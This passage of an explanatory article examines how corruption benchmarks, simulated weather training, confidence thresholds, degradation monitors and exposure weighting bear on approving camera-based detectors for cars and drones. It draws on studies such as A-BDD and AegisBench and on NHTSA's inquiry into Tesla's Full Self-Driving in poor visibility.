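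By Mintun's standard, the held-out set is fairly similar to the training set. Darkness is the brightness corruption with a factor below 1 instead of above 1, a dead camera is much like a lost frame, and the simulated snow lowers contrast as fog does. Noise is the only held-out corruption that doesn't closely resemble one used in training, and the gain on it is just as large.

The add-on's design probably explains this better than any general robustness to corruption does. With Lift-Splat-Shoot, the predicted map alone reaches an IoU of 26.7, and adding information from the damaged images raises it only to 29.0. A system that uses so little information from the current images should be little affected by damage to them. That is a legitimate way to handle a short fault, but success on held-out corruptions doesn't show that training on synthetic fog helps with real fog, which also lasts far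 longer than a few frames. The size of all these gains is also uncertain because the unrepaired systems' scores are suspiciously uniform.

### When simulated rain helped in real rain

Training on effects that resemble the test corruptions is a flaw when those corruptions are just a list of programs, but it is useful when the effects also resemble real conditions such as rain.

For *A-BDD* (2024), Assion, Gressner and colleagues at the company neurocat made 35 altered versions of each of 1,820 clear daytime images from BDD100K, covering rain, fog, overcast skies and low sun. Some versions combine rain streaks from a particle simulation with a grey sky, and others use estimated depth to add reflections on the road. The team set the strength of each effect by eye, without tuning it to improve any network's score.

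They took a DeepLabv3 network trained on BDD100K, which scores 61.4 mIoU there but only 50.7 on ACDC's real rain, and trained it further on different altered sets:

| Further training | mIoU on real rain (ACDC) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.7 |
| Simulated rain streaks, level 2 | 52.1 |
| Simulated rain streaks, level 4 | 52.0 |
| Simple fog filter from Albumentations | 51.3 |
| Simple sun filter from Albumentations | 51.1 |

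The gain of 1.4 points is about an eighth of the drop between the two datasets. Some of that drop comes from a different camera and different roads, which simulated rain can't be expected to fix. But fog and sun filters also helped in rain, by 0.6 and 0.4 points, so part of the gain may come from the additional training. The advantage specific to simulated rain may be less than 1 point. These rows were also selected from 50 altered sets, and if they are among the best, luck will have contributed to the gains.

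Assion and colleagues measured how far each set was from real rain photographs in the features of a neural network, and found that closer sets brought significantly larger gains. This pattern across the sets is more persuasive than any single score, and it repeats Mintun's finding with real rain in place of a synthetic corruption. It also fits Hahner's LiDAR experiment, in which the more accurate fog simulation was slightly better for training.

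For developers, this suggests choosing training effects by their distance to a small sample of photographs from the intended conditions, which need no labels for this. But the distance is only a rough guide. By one of the two measures Assion's group used, images with the simple fog filter were almost twice as far from real rain as the original training images were, yet training with the filter still helped.

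## What a deployment decision needs beyond a corruption score

Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a car may drive itself in town at up to 50 km/h in dry weather or light rain. The engineer needs to know how often the car will encounter heavier rain, from what distance it will then detect a pedestrian, and whether it will detect that its camera images are degraded. mPC, the average score over all corruptions and severity levels, provides none of this information.

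### Approved conditions and triggering conditions

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is approved for. An ODD can restrict the type of road, the speed, the time of day and the weather. A car whose ODD excludes fog can still drive into a fog bank halfway through a trip. It then has to recognise the fog and either stop safely or hand over to a driver in time.

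The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles without any part breaking. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. The sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a limitation of the system into dangerous behaviour. Under the standard, developers are expected to identify such conditions, judge whether the resulting risk is acceptable, and change the design or restrict its use if it isn't. They are also expected to look for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of yet.

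Corruption tests are best suited to finding weaknesses that engineers haven't anticipated, because an arbitrary set of effects may well expose one. For a known condition such as low sun, the developer has to trace every step from the glare to the missed pedestrian to the late braking. A corruption score covers only the step from a degraded image to a missed object.

Real recordings are scarce for the conditions that matter most. Assion and colleagues count fewer than 100 rainy images and fewer than 20 foggy ones among those in BDD100K with pixel labels. They see simulated weather as a way to fill such gaps in an operational design domain (ODD), but point out that image effects often lack the evidence needed to support a safety argument.

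### When equal weights pick the wrong detector

mPC's equal weights can decide which of two detectors wins. Take two invented ones, A and B. A is poor under the three noise corruptions and better than B under the other twelve.

| | Three noises | Other twelve | Equal average | Average if noise occurs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10 | 30 | 26.0 | 29.8 |
| Detector B | 28 | 26 | 26.4 | 26.0 |

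B wins on mPC, but A is the better choice for a camera that rarely produces noisy images. If noise makes up a share *w* of the conditions, A averages 30 − 20*w* and B averages 26 + 2*w*, so B wins only when *w* is above 4/22, or about 18%. Three of the fifteen corruptions are noise, which is 20%. If Hendrycks and Dietterich had included two noise corruptions instead of three, A would have won.

Exposure weighting replaces mPC's equal weights with each condition's share of driving. It also includes clear weather, which mPC leaves out.

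A rare condition can cause much of the harm. Suppose a system misses 0.5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 50% in dense fog, and the car meets 1% of its pedestrians in dense fog. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, it misses about 50 of the 9,900 in clear weather and 50 of the 100 in fog. About half the misses come from a condition that gets only 1% of the weight in an exposure-weighted average. Whoever approves the system needs the score and the exposure for each condition separately.

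### A confidence threshold chosen in daylight

A deployed detector reports only the boxes whose confidence exceeds some threshold. AP uses confidence only to rank detections, so it stays the same if fog halves every confidence value. But cars detected with a confidence of 0.8 in clear weather would then get 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would discard them all.

*AegisBench* therefore tests detectors at a fixed threshold. It chooses the threshold that works best on clean validation images for each model and dataset, then keeps it for all nine corruptions at three severity levels. The task is to detect people in two sets of aerial images: HERIDAL, which shows wilderness from high altitude, and SARD, which shows actors playing lost or injured people. The table gives the percentage of people detected on SARD at the highest severity.

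| SARD images | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.9 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| Rain | 77.8 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Motion blur | 39.8 | 32.9 | 47.8 |
| Smoke | 30.3 | 31.9 | 39.1 |
| Dust | 16.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Low light | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The low-light images keep 4.5% of the original light, about as much as at dusk. All three models find nobody in them, on HERIDAL as well. AP is also practically zero, so the confidence threshold isn't the cause. In milder darkness, the threshold does contribute to missed people. At the lowest level on SARD, RT-DETR finds 26.0% of the people but has an AP of 42.1. AP can't be higher than the share of people a detector finds with no threshold, so RT-DETR detects at least 42% of them and then discards many for low confidence. A lower threshold would recover some but cause more false alarms.

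False alarms can also rise when the threshold stays the same. In simulated glare from water, Faster R-CNN's false detections rise from 33 to 655, leaving only about half of its boxes correct.

The study also tested YOLOv11 on 300 real drone photographs taken at dusk or night, and the model found 2 of the 759 people in them. Darkness may explain only part of this failure, because the photographs show city scenes, unlike the model's training images, and there was no daytime comparison. Further training on the two milder levels of simulated darkness raised YOLOv11's recall at the strongest level from zero to 18.8%, but the model still found only 4 of the 759 people in the real photographs.

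The boxes that remain in degraded images mostly stay on the right person, so failures are hard to spot. An operator who sees no boxes can't tell whether the hillside is empty or the detector has stopped working. *AegisBench* recommends publishing recall and precision for each named condition at the threshold the system will actually use, along with a threshold-free score. For blur and rain, it also recommends reporting the image size and the typical size of a person in pixels. Most people are about the same size in HERIDAL and SARD, but the benchmark's strongest motion blur is 100 pixels long on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, and hardly anyone is detected on HERIDAL at that setting.

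### Nearby pedestrians and successive frames

AP counts a missed pedestrian 15 metres ahead the same as one 80 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. If its detector misses the nearer pedestrian, the car will hit them, but it still has more than four seconds to detect the farther one before it must brake.

The distance at which the car must detect a pedestrian depends on the ODD. At 120 km/h, the same car needs about 96 metres to stop. On snow, where it may brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 39 metres from 50 km/h, so it must detect pedestrians from farther away in the same weather that makes them harder to see. Neither mPC nor the severity levels include distances. A more useful score would be the share of pedestrians detected while they are still beyond the car's stopping distance, reported separately for each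 condition.

It also matters how misses are spread over time, because a car gets many chances to detect the same person. Suppose a detector misses half of all pedestrians in each frame. If the misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing a given pedestrian ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. If fog or glare hides the same pedestrians in every frame, the chance is one in two. Ten frames can take a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

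Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C contain only separate still images, on which both detectors would have the same recall. Freshly generated noise in each frame is closer to the first case, and a low sun straight ahead is closer to the second. A corruption score may therefore overstate the danger of noise relative to glare, even if both lower the score equally.

### Can a detector tell that it is failing?

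A driving system that can detect when its perception is unreliable can slow down or alert the driver. In 2023 Oksuz and colleagues, who made the version of COCO-C with one corruption per image, proposed "self-aware" detectors that can reject an entire image as unreliable. Low confidence can be a warning sign, but a detector that finds nothing in a foggy image outputs no boxes and therefore no confidence scores to check.

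Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, measure the state of the image instead. They add a small network that turns the detector's internal features into a short vector **z**. During training, it learns to give similar vectors to different pictures with the same degradation, and different vectors to pictures with different degradations. The average vector of clean images, **μ**, then serves as a reference point, and the warning score of an image *x* is its distance from that point:

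$$S(x) = 1 - \mathbf{z}(x)^{\top}\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

A threshold set on clean images decides when the score triggers a warning.

The group rates such monitors by AUROC, the chance that a random degraded image gets a higher warning score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. On COCO images with ImageNet-C's corruptions, their monitor reaches 88.6% at level 1 and 97.1% at level 5. A RetinaNet detector's confidence values reach only 52.9% and 77.7%.

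Real weather is harder to recognise, though simulated weather in the training helps:

| Real-weather data | AUROC, no simulated weather in training | AUROC, with it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Seeing Through Fog, dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| DSERT-RoLL, dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |

The improvement suggests that ImageNet-C's weather effects resemble real weather closely enough to help a monitor recognise it, though recognising weather is easier than finding cars in it.

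Still, an AUROC of 81.5% means that in almost one of five pairs of a clear and a degraded image, the clear image gets the higher warning score. Even a good monitor would need to combine several frames, because at ten frames a second, false warnings on 5% of clear frames would give a driver 30 false warnings a minute. Becker and colleagues' monitor judges each frame separately, and they leave tests on video to later work. They also caution that the score measures degradation, not failure, since a detector may cope with a blurred image and miss a pedestrian in a sharp one.

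### The inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system, which the driver must supervise at all times. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

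In March 2026 the agency advanced the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had linked nine crashes to the problem and planned to examine six more incidents. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system didn't detect the poor visibility in the crashes under review, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla had started work on an update to its visibility monitoring in June 2024, and its own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

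In 2024 the inquiry focused on a suspected failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. Since 2026 it has focused on a suspected failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, which mPC doesn't measure.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 questions. The agency asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after the first sign of it, how long it then takes to warn the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise. The analysis was still open in August, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

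Of the three conditions in the original four crashes, ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions include only fog, and the simulated fog doesn't thicken with distance. A detector whose AP in fog fell from 30 to 0 at every severity level would lose only two points of mPC. The brightness corruption lightens the whole image, whereas a low sun washes out part of it, often the road ahead. Assion's group simulates glare by placing a sun in the sky and adding shadows, so a benchmark could include it.

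Fog may also be a poor substitute for dust. In *AegisBench*, dust did far more harm than smoke, although images with either had almost the same contrast.

NHTSA selected the nine crashes for poor visibility, so they don't prove that glare is more dangerous than noise. They don't give a crash rate either. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, and it suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. Without the mileage driven in fog or glare, nobody can calculate the exposure weights for these conditions.

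### What cheap screening can support

A defender of corruption tests can reply that they were never meant to replace road tests. Michaelis and colleagues presented theirs only as an approximation. Such tests also need little hardware. *AegisBench*, for example, runs on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Simulation also isolates one condition at a time, which is rarely possible with photographs of real disasters because there is seldom a clear picture of the same scene for comparison.

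This is a good reason to use the tests as a first filter. A collapse like the one in low light is reason enough to investigate before anyone relies on the system at night. The remedy can be as simple as having a drone measure the ambient light and alert its operator when the detector is no longer reliable. But engineers should look at the corrupted images before rejecting a detector, since misplaced labels or badly scaled fog can also produce a very low score.

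Screening also works well for comparing successive versions of one system. If an update leaves clean performance unchanged but halves the score in simulated fog, the developer has grounds to hold it back until tests in real fog explain the drop. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for comparisons of this kind and asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a term in the company's internal documents.

A developer choosing among different detectors should test several of those with the best corruption scores in real weather, not only the winner. An estimate from the published correlation suggests that even the full set of corruptions ranked about one in four pairs of segmentation networks in the wrong order for real bad weather. A good score can justify including a detector in real-weather tests, but approving it for fog requires recordings from fog, with results reported by distance and at the threshold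 the car will use.
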